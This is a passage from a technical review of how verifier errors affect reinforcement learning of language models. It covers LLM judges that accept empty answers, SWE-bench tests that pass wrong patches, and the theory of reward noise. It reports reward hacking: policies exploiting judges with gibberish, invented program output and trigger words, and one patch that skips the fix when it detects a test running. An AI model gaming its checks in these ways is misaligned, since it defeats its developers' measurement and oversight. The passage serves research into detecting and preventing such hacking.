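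Huang and colleagues estimated the oracle reward by having GPT-4o score the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. On DeepScaleR, the training reward rose sharply after about 450 steps while the oracle reward fell, steeply towards the end. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish, and the judge used for the training reward accepted both. The same divergence began at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and step 200 in general science.

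Huang and colleagues afterwards audited the verifiers with 13 kinds of deceptive answer to 471 problems. An audit like this can reveal a weakness, but not whether a particular policy will find it. Empty symbols fooled the fine-tuned judge 29.5% of the time and the untrained judge 23.6% of the time, yet the policy never exploited the untrained judge. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find that judge's flaws. Luck could also explain the difference, since they report only one run per verifier on each dataset. General-verifier accepted 28.5% of wrong answers that came with a fake explanation, but training with it still produced some of the best models in the table.

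xVerify-3B, the judge that did best on the probe, also did well in training. The main deceptive patterns fooled it at most 1.1% of the time, and when it served as the judge on DeepScaleR, the training and oracle rewards stayed within 0.004 of each other. Huang and colleagues recommend such discriminative verifiers, which return a verdict without writing reasoning, partly because there is no reasoning for deceptive text to derail.

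### Judges that approve empty text

Judges that return only a verdict can still be fooled. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested many judges that answered only YES or NO, and some accepted responses with no content.

A collapsed training run exposed a flaw in its judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which compared each response with a reference answer. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and it ended up writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the judge kept marking correct. According to Gupta and Joshi's review, 94.26% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:".

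Zhao and colleagues then tried ten such responses, including a blank space and a colon, on questions from five benchmarks. None of the ten contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive. The table lists each judge's average false positive rate, its rate for the worst combination of phrase and benchmark, and its agreement with human markers on 500 ordinary responses.

| Judge | Average | Worst case | Agreement with people (kappa) |
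|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | – |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | – |
| Multi-sub RM, a trained verifier | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with people on ordinary responses but accepted two thirds of the empty ones. An audit based only on ordinary responses would have rated it highly. The same weakness could affect any audit that uses GPT-4o for its labels, as Huang and colleagues did, because people checked those labels on real attempts at the problems. In Huang and colleagues' training runs, though, GPT-4o's scores fell when the policy began to cheat.

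The judge's prompt matters as much as the model. Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate then fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended reasoning questions. The prompt may explain why the same model accepted empty symbols just 0.4% of the time in Huang and colleagues' probe, where the standard prompt for untrained judges left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsense.

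Giving the judges more computation did not reliably reduce false positives. Zhao and colleagues had the judges reason before answering and took a majority vote over five attempts. The average false positive rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Tests that accept wrong patches

Software tests can also accept wrong work. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects. A model writes a patch, which must pass the task's tests. For 49 of these tasks, Rajan (2026, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran each passing patch alongside the developers' fix, on inputs chosen to expose differences.

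Of 127 attempted patches, 25 passed, spread across 14 tasks. On three of those tasks, every passing patch was essentially the real fix. On the other 11, or 22.4% of all tasks audited, the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the real fix. One such patch skipped the fix only when it detected that a test was running. An earlier version of the audit included the other three tasks and reported 28.6%, which Gupta and Joshi's review gives as 28.5%.

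The rate depends heavily on the attacker. For 57.8% of the tasks, averaged over three runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found a passing patch that behaved differently. That attacker could see part of the developers' fix, which a policy in training could not. When it could not see any of the fix, the rate was 32.0%. A patch that behaves differently may still be valid. When Rajan counted only differences on inputs that the bug report mentions, the 57.8% fell to 21.8%.

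These figures are shares of tasks whose tests accept at least one wrong patch, not false positive rates, and most of the attacker's patches failed. To see what tests accept from an agent that hasn't been told to cheat, Rajan examined 873 passing patches from data that developers had used to train a coding model. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix on a case described in the task, and a reviewing model judged 6.9% to be wrong.

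Adding tests can create the opposite error, rejecting correct patches. A language model wrote new tests to block the bad patches, but 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result (61.9%) rejected the developers' own fix. Using these tests as a reward would penalize correct work. Rajan also had a model judge whether each new test blocked its target. Of the approved tests that could be checked by running them, the judge was wrong about 30 of 61.

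### Do rules reject and judges accept?

These audits give some support to the common generalisation that rules err mostly by rejecting correct answers and judging models by accepting wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a direct comparison on 500 mathematics problems. A rule rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a judging model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

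However, some rule-based checkers accept wrong answers, and some judges reject correct ones. Xin's rule-based cascade accepts wrong answers above 10,000. Gupta and Joshi describe another rule-based checker, for puzzles in which the model must infer a general rule from examples. It tests only whether the examples get the right labels, so a model can list the labels without finding the rule. One model did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. The judge xVerify-3B rejected 43% of the correct mathematics answers in *VerifyBench*. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM rejected 39.2% of correct responses and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones.

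The generalisation also partly reflects what auditors chose to look for. Testing a verifier with equivalent rewritings of a correct answer can expose only false negatives, while testing it with empty responses or deliberately bad patches can expose only false positives. An audit that uses only one of these kinds of test doesn't show which error is more common.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker errs by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting correct ones depends on what it tests and who built it, not on whether it is a rule, a test suite or a model. What the checker tests explains most of the exceptions. A rule that compares notation rejects correct answers written in other notations, while a rule that tests a proxy for the goal accepts anything that satisfies it. Even Lean certifies only the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem.

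There is less evidence on whether a checker's errors depend on who built it. That evidence comes largely from tests that a language model wrote for Rajan. Those tests mostly rejected the correct fix, while SWE-bench's original tests accepted wrong patches. But the original tests also reject correct work. In an OpenAI audit that Rajan cites, the tests for at least 59.4% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks rejected correct solutions.

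## What verifier errors do during training

Counting a verifier's errors in an audit isn't enough to predict how they will affect a model trained on its verdicts. Systematic errors can teach the policy a habit, such as using a particular word because the verifier accepts any response that contains it. Random errors, whose probability depends only on whether the response is correct, are easier to analyse, and most of the theory is about them.

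### How random errors shrink the learning signal

Suppose a verifier has a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.3. A correct response then earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one earns 0.1, so the gap between them is 0.6 instead of 1. In the notation from earlier,

$$E[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^* = 0.1 + 0.6\, r^*.$$

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. If a verifier accepts 70% of correct responses and 10% of wrong ones, with a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 otherwise, and half the responses are correct, the group's average is 0.4. After subtraction, correct responses average +0.3 and wrong ones −0.3, compared with +0.5 and −0.5 under a perfect verifier. The subtraction cancels the baseline reward of 0.1 that correct and wrong responses share, and what remains is 0.6 times what a perfect verifier would give.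 This factor is Youden's J, the share of correct responses accepted minus the share of wrong responses accepted. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong responses equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong responses more often.

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors also change. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. With half the responses correct, this difference is 1.22 in the example, against 2.00 for a perfect verifier, so about 61% of the signal remains. With 90% correct, it is 1.25 against 3.33, so 38% remains.

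Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, argues that GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels J exactly, because multiplying every reward by a constant leaves the advantages unchanged. But random errors don't scale every reward this way. Each reward is still 0 or 1, and only the average rewards for correct and incorrect answers move closer together, so the standard deviation doesn't shrink in proportion.

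Hou's experiments show that a small amount of noise can do little harm in training. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model trained on grade-school problems for 80 steps, with 10% of verdicts flipped (J = 0.8), kept 91% of the normal improvement with one random seed and 106% with another. With 30% flipped (J = 0.4), two seeds kept 61% and 83%, measured on a different set of questions. Flipping 10% of verdicts did more damage when the verifier was used to pick the best of 32 responses from the untrained model, where 43% of the possible gain was lost. One wrong acceptance can decide which response is picked, while training averages over thousands of verdicts.

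### Learning, drift and anti-learning

Rad and colleagues sort the possible responses to a prompt into recurring ways of reasoning and follow p, the total probability of the wrong ones. In the simplest version, with learning rate η, it changes over time as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\, \frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\, [p(1-p)]^2.$$

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of training. Wrong responses die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is zero, training favors neither outcome, though chance can still move the policy. Rad and colleagues summarize the positive case as "rate, not fate", since noise changes how fast the policy improves but not where it ends up.

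They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipping verdicts at fixed rates. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. The table gives average accuracy over five runs of 1,410 steps.

| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
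| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The directions match the theory. The claim about fate is less secure, because every noisy run ended below the clean one and training stopped before the noisy runs could catch up. Rad and colleagues leave the question of final accuracy open. They also suggest why a J of only −0.1 did so much damage. As the policy gets worse, it may write longer responses that reach the length limit and score 0. These extra false negatives would lower J further.

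The theory assumes that the verifier accepts all wrong responses with one fixed probability and all correct responses with another. It also assumes small updates, fresh rollouts and groups large enough that their averages are close to the expected values. The policy must sometimes solve the problem at the start, since training cannot reinforce a correct response that never appears. The "rate, not fate" result also assumes no penalty for drifting from the reference model. With that penalty, training settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower J moves that point towards lower accuracy, so noise affects where training ends as well as how fast it gets there.

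### Whether extra compute closes the gap

A longer run should make up for noise that only slows training, and Rad and colleagues estimate that a verifier with J = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as a perfect one. But their equation gives a larger slowdown when wrong responses must become rare. For the verifier with error rates of 0.1 and 0.3, going from 50% wrong responses to 1% takes about four times as many steps as with a perfect verifier, and getting to 0.1% takes about twelve times as many. With a perfect verifier, σ shrinks as mistakes become rare, so GRPO's division by σ amplifies the few that remain. False negatives prevent this amplification because correct responses keep getting mixed scores, which keeps σ large.

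*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested whether compute can make up for an inaccurate verifier. It trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, injected both kinds of verifier error and varied the number of rollouts per prompt. The gap in accuracy persisted, and additional rollouts brought sharply diminishing returns. This suggests that more rollouts can't fully make up for a poor verifier, but it doesn't refute the equation. More rollouts make each update's averages more precise without changing J or adding updates, while the theory is about additional steps.

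The ICML study also found that false negatives did more damage than false positives, whereas false positives did more damage at J = 0.3 in Rad and colleagues' experiment. Both results are consistent with the J/σ formula. At the same J, a verifier with only false positives gives a weaker signal than one with only false negatives when fewer than half the responses are correct, and a stronger signal when more than half are. At J = 0.3 and 13% correct, roughly where Rad and colleagues' model started, the difference in average advantage between correct and incorrect responses is 0.68 with false positives and 1.55 with false negatives. At 80% correct, it is 1.26 and 0.70. GSM8K is an easy benchmark, so the ICML models may have spent more of their training with over half their responses correct.

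J doesn't predict every result when errors are random, either. Gupta and Joshi review an experiment by Lv and colleagues, who reversed the rewards for 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of the MATH benchmark, compared with 75.85% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, although J was then 0.4. Gupta and Joshi also review a study by Plesner and colleagues, in which reversing the rewards for up to 15% of whole groups of rollouts kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run. Reversing the rewards for 10% of individual rollouts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

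### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran the most controlled study of systematic errors, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They used sums of three to six long decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can generate these without limit and check them exactly, so the verifier's only errors would be the ones they injected. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four rollouts per problem. In each main run, they gave the verifier one flaw and tracked the oracle reward alongside the training reward.

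They sort the flawed runs by what happens to the oracle reward. In a delay, it lags behind the clean run but ends close to it. In a plateau, it rises and then stalls well below the clean run. In a collapse, it falls, sometimes almost to zero. The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems after training.

| Flaw in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% | – |
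| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use displayed equations | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
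| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

OLMo reached 80.0%, which is 13.5 points below the clean run after the same number of steps, so "delay" is a generous label. The Qwen plateaus are also less impressive than they look, because sampling the untrained model at a lower temperature, which favours its more probable tokens, raised its accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3%.

Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Nearly all correct answers failed at first, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo kept writing in English but learned to use repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. A policy can avoid these rejections only if it can change the feature that causes them. If a verifier rejects every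 answer in one subject, the policy can't learn that subject from it.

The false positive rate of the verifier that accepted near misses rose almost to 1 by about step 50. Nearly every rollout then passed, so the advantages were zero and learning stalled. Egashira and colleagues next accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. This verifier made strictly fewer errors at the start than the two-sided one, but it produced worse models, especially for OLMo. They suggest that it trained the policy to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

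The opening brace in Huang and colleagues' training runs and the stock opening phrases in Zhao and colleagues' run were the same kind of trigger, though nobody had planted those flaws.

### Why "python" was worse than "Certainly"

Either word guaranteed a reward of 1, while only about one response in five was otherwise correct at the start of training, so the reward strongly favored using either word. The two words differed in what came with them.

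Under the "Certainly" verifier, the policy put the word at the start of its solution and did the sum as before. Once every response contained the word, every response passed and the policy stopped improving. Under the "python" verifier, the policy stopped working out the sum and began to write Python code followed by output, which it had to guess because it couldn't run the code. One response gave about −33.05 for the sum above, which comes to 79.637.

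Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage. They score the responses with the perfect verifier, compute the advantages, and average them over the responses that contain the trigger t:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^*.$$

Here S_t is the set of responses containing the trigger and A* is the advantage under the oracle reward. For example, if half of all responses are right, then in a large group the right ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If responses containing a given phrase are right 60% of the time, the phrase has a conditional advantage of +0.2, and if they are right 40% of the time, it has −0.2.

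To test how well this measure predicts the outcome, they trained OLMo once with each of 51 three-word trigger phrases. Four of them show the pattern.

| Rewarded phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

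Phrases that accompany correct answers spread with them and cause a plateau, even when they start out rare. Phrases that accompany wrong answers cause a collapse if they are common, as with "reason step by", where the policy ended up repeating the prompt. If such a phrase is rarer, correct arithmetic can spread first, and the phrase dies out before training has reinforced it much. "Let me verify", for example, had almost the same conditional advantage as "reason step by" but did no visible harm.

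The conditional advantage depends on both the policy and the trigger, so the same verifier flaw can ruin training for one model and have no effect on another. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote "python" during training, so rewarding that word had no effect, but rewarding "Certainly" made it plateau much lower than the base models. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo model showed the same delay, plateau and collapse as the smaller one, so size alone did not protect it.

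Whether a model learns to exploit the trigger word also depends on how often the verifier accepts it. When the verifier accepted "python" only 80% of the time, Qwen's reward began to fall but recovered after about step 100. At 50%, neither model exploited the word. Correct answers still pass every time, so as the policy gets better at arithmetic, solving the problem earns more reward on average than using a word that passes half the time.

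These results show the limit of the analysis based on J. The "python" verifier had a very low false positive rate at the start, so its J was close to 1 and an audit before training would have rated it highly. But the theory assumes that every wrong response is equally likely to pass, and here one kind always passed. As that kind became more common, the false positive rate rose and J fell.

Occasionally using a perfect verifier helped with plateaus more than with collapse. Using it on one step in ten made the plateaus more like delays. Egashira and colleagues had to use it on every second step to prevent the "python" collapse. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

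### Leaky tests that inflated the reward

Ordinary test suites have different flaws from planted words. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models on MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. These tests accept some wrong programs, and they accept the same ones every time. One arm of the experiment used the original tests for the reward, and the other used about 105 additional tests per exercise instead of the original tests. Both arms used the same 250 exercises, the same five random seeds and 400 steps. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the analysis and the size of a meaningful difference before collecting the data.

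Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct earned 8.37 points more training reward with the original tests, but it finished only 0.20 points behind on held-out exercises, where both arms were scored with the additional tests. The one-sided 95% upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points, half the preregistered margin of 1.5.

The share of wrong programs among rewarded responses barely changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last, a difference that chance could explain. The untrained model already produced the same kinds of wrong output, so Zhang concludes that the tests were selecting existing mistakes rather than teaching new ones. The 55 verified wrong answers to the exercise that most persistently let wrong programs pass were all different programs. In most groups, correct programs also passed and got the same advantage as the wrong ones. The passing programs were all wrong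 in only 11.9% of the groups with a passing response.

Zhang checked all 2,821 of these false positives and found that 47.57% were wrong programs. The rest had failed the additional tests for other reasons, such as a faulty test or an invalid input, so the 8.37 points overstate how much reward went to bad code.

The effect on held-out accuracy was small, but both arms improved by less than 3 points over the untrained model, so there wasn't much learning for the leaky tests to spoil. The data do not rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be around a third of the improvement. In two other model families, Zhang extended training to 800 steps and found no growth in the share of groups where only wrong programs passed, although one family had too little data to detect a modest rise. The study therefore shows that a leaky suite need not lead to reward hacking within a few hundred steps, but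 it does not establish whether the same is true of larger models or longer runs.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

A verifier that compares answers perfectly can still give the wrong reward if the reference answer is wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026) studied this case in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, after others had reported that models learn almost as well from incorrect answer keys as from correct ones. Shao, Li and colleagues had built one such key from Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers that a checker had marked wrong. Zhu and Kang rechecked the key and removed 16.4% of the labels, mostly because they were correct. These correct answers had been marked wrong because the original reference answer listed only one of several valid solutions or the checker missed an equivalent form.

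On the remaining 12,769 problems, every label was wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on them scored lower than when trained on clean labels, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another American mathematics competition. Rewarding the policy only for putting its answer in a box gave a similar result. Averaged over the benchmarks, the loss in accuracy grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%.

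These labels were easy to satisfy because they were the model's own mistakes. The average training reward was 149% higher than with clean labels, and the policy's outputs became less varied. Zhu and Kang describe a "confirmation bias loop", in which the policy earns rewards for the errors it already tends to make and stops exploring alternatives. Given several attempts at each problem, the trained model solved fewer problems than the untrained one.

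Random labels did more harm than labels taken from the model's own mistakes. With random integers as the reference answers, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Zhu and Kang don't isolate the cause, but it may be that nearly every response failed, so the few that matched by chance had a large influence. In a group of 16, a single accepted rollout gets an advantage of +3.75.

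Errors made by people were similarly harmful. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found mistakes in 372 of them. Five base models were each 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. Formulas that correct for known error rates did not reliably recover the lost accuracy.

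### Why these results are compatible

These studies seem to disagree about whether verifier errors matter, mostly because the errors they tested differ in two ways. They differ in whether the verifier still accepts correct responses and in whether a model can earn false rewards on many prompts with a single habit.

| Error | Correct responses still pass? | One habit works on many prompts? | Effect |
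|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips with J above 0 | Usually | No | Slower learning, often lower accuracy for the same budget |
| "Certainly" | Yes | Yes, alongside correct arithmetic | Plateau |
| "python" | Yes | Yes, in place of correct arithmetic | Collapse |
| Leaky MBPP tests | Mostly | No, each exercise accepts different wrong programs | Inflated reward, no measurable loss on held-out tasks |
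| The model's own wrong answers as labels | No | Partly, through shared mistakes in reasoning | Lower accuracy |

The leaky tests and the wrong labels both consistently accept certain wrong answers. But a leaky test suite also accepts correct programs, so J is usually positive for the exercise. A wrong label rejects the correct answer and accepts a particular wrong one, which makes J negative for that question. The amount of error also differed, because Zhu and Kang's largest losses came from answer keys with no correct labels.

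"Python" was worse than any individual leaky test because the policy could pass every problem by learning one habit. A wrong program that passes the tests for one exercise usually earns no reward on the next. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their survey that whether the policy can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs. The evidence comes mainly from small models and short tasks, and it gives developers no formula for predicting the outcome of training with a natural verifier.

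### Random rewards that improved Qwen models

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, although a reward chosen by coin flip has J = 0 and in theory should not improve the model. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, according to Gupta and Joshi's review, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025.

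Shao and colleagues attribute this effect to the limit that GRPO places on each update. If the limit is 20%, GRPO stops pushing a token with probability 0.5 once its probability falls below 0.4 or rises above 0.6. A token with probability 0.01 reaches its upper limit at 0.012, but for a token with probability 0.9 the upper limit would be 1.08, so upward pushes are never blocked. Random rewards push up and down equally often, but because the limit blocks these pushes unequally, tokens that were already likely gain on average. This strengthens Qwen's existing habit of reasoning in code, which Shao and colleagues think helps it with mathematics.

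*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) accepts that this bias exists but disputes its effect, arguing that it brings out memorized answers. The paper attributes the memorization to contamination, meaning that the benchmark's problems were in the model's original training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.60% of the problems, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. On this account, Qwen already assigned high probability to the memorized answers, and random rewards helped it retrieve them once it had learned the answer format. Random rewards brought no meaningful improvement on newly generated ten-step calculations, which the model couldn't have seen before.

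Researchers have not settled on either account. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that other researchers attribute the gains to evaluation artifacts and have seen random rewards reduce accuracy. Gupta and Joshi describe a third explanation, that the gains come from the strength of the model. Its supporters calculate that the bias from GRPO's limit is too small to provide a useful signal, and they report gains in models outside the Qwen family. The studies used different prompts, limits and models, so their results are hard to compare directly.

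Whatever the mechanism, if random rewards can add 21 points on a benchmark, a gain of that size with an imperfect verifier is not evidence that the verifier was good enough. Training the same model with random rewards and testing it on the same benchmark shows how much of the gain doesn't depend on correct feedback.

### When the measured gain is in doubt

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu et al., 2025) argues that many reported gains mix real improvement with changes in how researchers measure it. Researchers often give the trained model more attempts per question than the base model, so some of the difference comes from the extra attempts.

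Tu and colleagues tested how much such choices matter by re-evaluating published models with the same sampling budget, verifier and family of prompts. The score of one 1.5-billion-parameter model, Open-RS3, fell from a reported 46.70% on AIME 2024 to 30.94%. DeepScaleR-1.5B fell from 43.10% to 38.54%, while *DAPO*'s model rose slightly, from 50.00% to 51.56%. The published figures had used different numbers of samples and different ways of averaging, so the gaps reflect how sensitive the scores are to these choices, not how much anyone exaggerated. Changes in seed and decoding settings alone moved AIME scores by 3 to 5 points, which is as large as many of the verifier effects in this section.

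Tu and colleagues also looked for contamination by showing models the first 80% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right final answer to 58.0% of MATH-500 problems and to none from AIME 2025. AIME problems are harder, so memorization may not explain the whole drop. A Llama model scored 2.8% on MATH-500, but it may be worse at mathematics. Reproducing the missing text of a problem is stronger evidence of contamination, because skill at mathematics doesn't help much with that.

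Training can also cause attempt inflation, in which a model answers questions it would previously have declined. On a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered, while a version trained for reasoning with reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions both attempted, accuracy barely changed, from 17.4% to 17.1%. A version trained only to imitate worked reasoning left 76 unanswered, so reinforcement learning isn't the only cause. A score that counts right answers and ignores wrong ones would still rise with the extra attempts.

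### What a training run should log

Besides the training reward, a training run needs an oracle reward estimated on a sample of the policy's current responses, and the two rewards have to use separate checks. Hou at first validated some runs with the same format check used to train them, and the logged accuracy was close to 100% for all 80 steps. When scored properly, those models reached 26.0% and 22.5% accuracy.

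The same labelled sample gives the false positive and false negative rates, which developers should track during training as well as before it. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the false positive rate could go from low to nearly 1 within 50 steps, so checking only at the start and end wouldn't show when the problem began. Catching a change like that doesn't take a large sample. If 400 labelled responses include 200 wrong ones, a false positive rate of 10% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Small samples will still miss a rare trigger in its early stages.

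An error rate averaged over all prompts can hide a problem concentrated in some of them. In Zhang's experiment, false positives made up 45.9% of rewarded responses on exercises that a check before training had flagged as leaky, and 2.1% on the others. Logging error rates by type of prompt would show this difference. Keeping a selection of accepted responses for people to read also takes little effort, and a reader would notice made-up program output before it became apparent in an average.

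A single training run cannot establish that a verifier is safe. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which 5 of 10 seeds collapsed when the policy trained against a judging model, mostly because the policy learned to give empty responses, which the judge accepted. If half of all seeds collapse, one run has a 50% chance of looking healthy, and three runs have a 12.5% chance of all looking healthy. Tu and colleagues ask for results from at least three seeds, reported with their spread.

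Researchers also need to test more than one model family, because one model may never produce the trigger that ruins another, and because Qwen models can improve on some benchmarks without a useful reward. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi recommend adding comparison runs with random and format-only rewards, and at least one benchmark published after the model's training data was collected.

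## Making the correctness score more accurate

Adding scores for reasoning or confidence does not fix a wrong correctness score, so it makes sense to measure correctness accurately first. Developers can recheck doubtful verdicts, adjust the rewards for the checker's known error rates, or replace the single verdict with a grade.

### Rechecking rejected answers

Rule-based mathematics checkers seldom accept wrong answers, so most of their mistakes are rejections of correct ones. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected about 226,000 responses that had a final answer in a box but failed Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker. They had two language models recheck each response and counted an answer as correct only if both models accepted it. By this standard, 38.5% of the rejected answers were correct. A manual review of 200 of these found one mistake.

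The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were wrong, not the false negative rate. Some of the disagreements are debatable, since the list of acceptable variations includes 1.3% for a reference answer of 1.27%. The most common cause was a difference in ordinary-language wording, as when the model wrote "odd" and the reference answer was "Any odd number of participants".

These mistakes waste prompts during training. Early in one GRPO run, Prime Verifier marked every rollout wrong for 50% of prompts, while the language models did so for only 35%. The 15% of prompts that account for the difference had at least one correct rollout, but every reward was 0, so the policy learned nothing from them.

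TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned to catch such cases. It takes the question, the reference answer and the policy's boxed answer, and returns "True" or "False". As in Huang and colleagues' hybrid verifiers, the training system runs it only after the rule rejects an answer, which adds about 6% to the training time. Policies trained with a version that reasons before deciding performed about equally well, but a run took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7.

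The table compares policies trained with and without TinyV. HardVerify-Math is a set of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues chose because their answers are hard to check. The last column shows the average score on three ordinary mathematics benchmarks.

| Policy | Reward | HardVerify-Math | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rule alone | 58.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rule, then TinyV | 68.7% | 49.7% |
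| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rule alone | 62.7% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rule, then TinyV | 69.1% | 56.9% |

The gains average 2.6 and 2.8 points over all four benchmarks, but most of that comes from HardVerify-Math. The general-purpose Qwen model hardly improved on the other three. One reason may be that a language model graded HardVerify-Math, while Prime Verifier graded the others and would still mark correct answers in unusual notation as wrong. Xu and colleagues also trained on problems that had already produced false negatives, and TinyV would have less to fix in a more typical training set.

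The TinyV paper doesn't report how often the model accepts a wrong answer. Developers need this number most, because false positives are the only mistakes that the second check can add. Suppose 30 of 100 rollouts are correct, and the rule accepts 24 of them and no wrong ones. If the small model recovers 5 of the 6 missing answers but also accepts 4 of the 70 wrong ones, Youden's J rises from 0.80 to 0.91, but 4 of the 33 rewarded rollouts are now wrong. That is a good trade if the 4 mistakes have nothing in common, but it may be a very bad one if they share a feature that the policy can reproduce. TinyV sees only the boxed answer, so persuasive text elsewhere in the response can't mislead it, but the box could still contain the lone brace that fooled Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge.

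Even a large gain in verifier accuracy may improve the trained policy only slightly. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which xVerify was far more accurate than Math-Verify on a fixed sample, but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

### Correcting for known error rates

A correction formula leaves the verdicts alone and changes how much each one counts. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two such formulas. The backward correction takes the observed reward, subtracts the false positive rate and divides by J:

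$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}.$$

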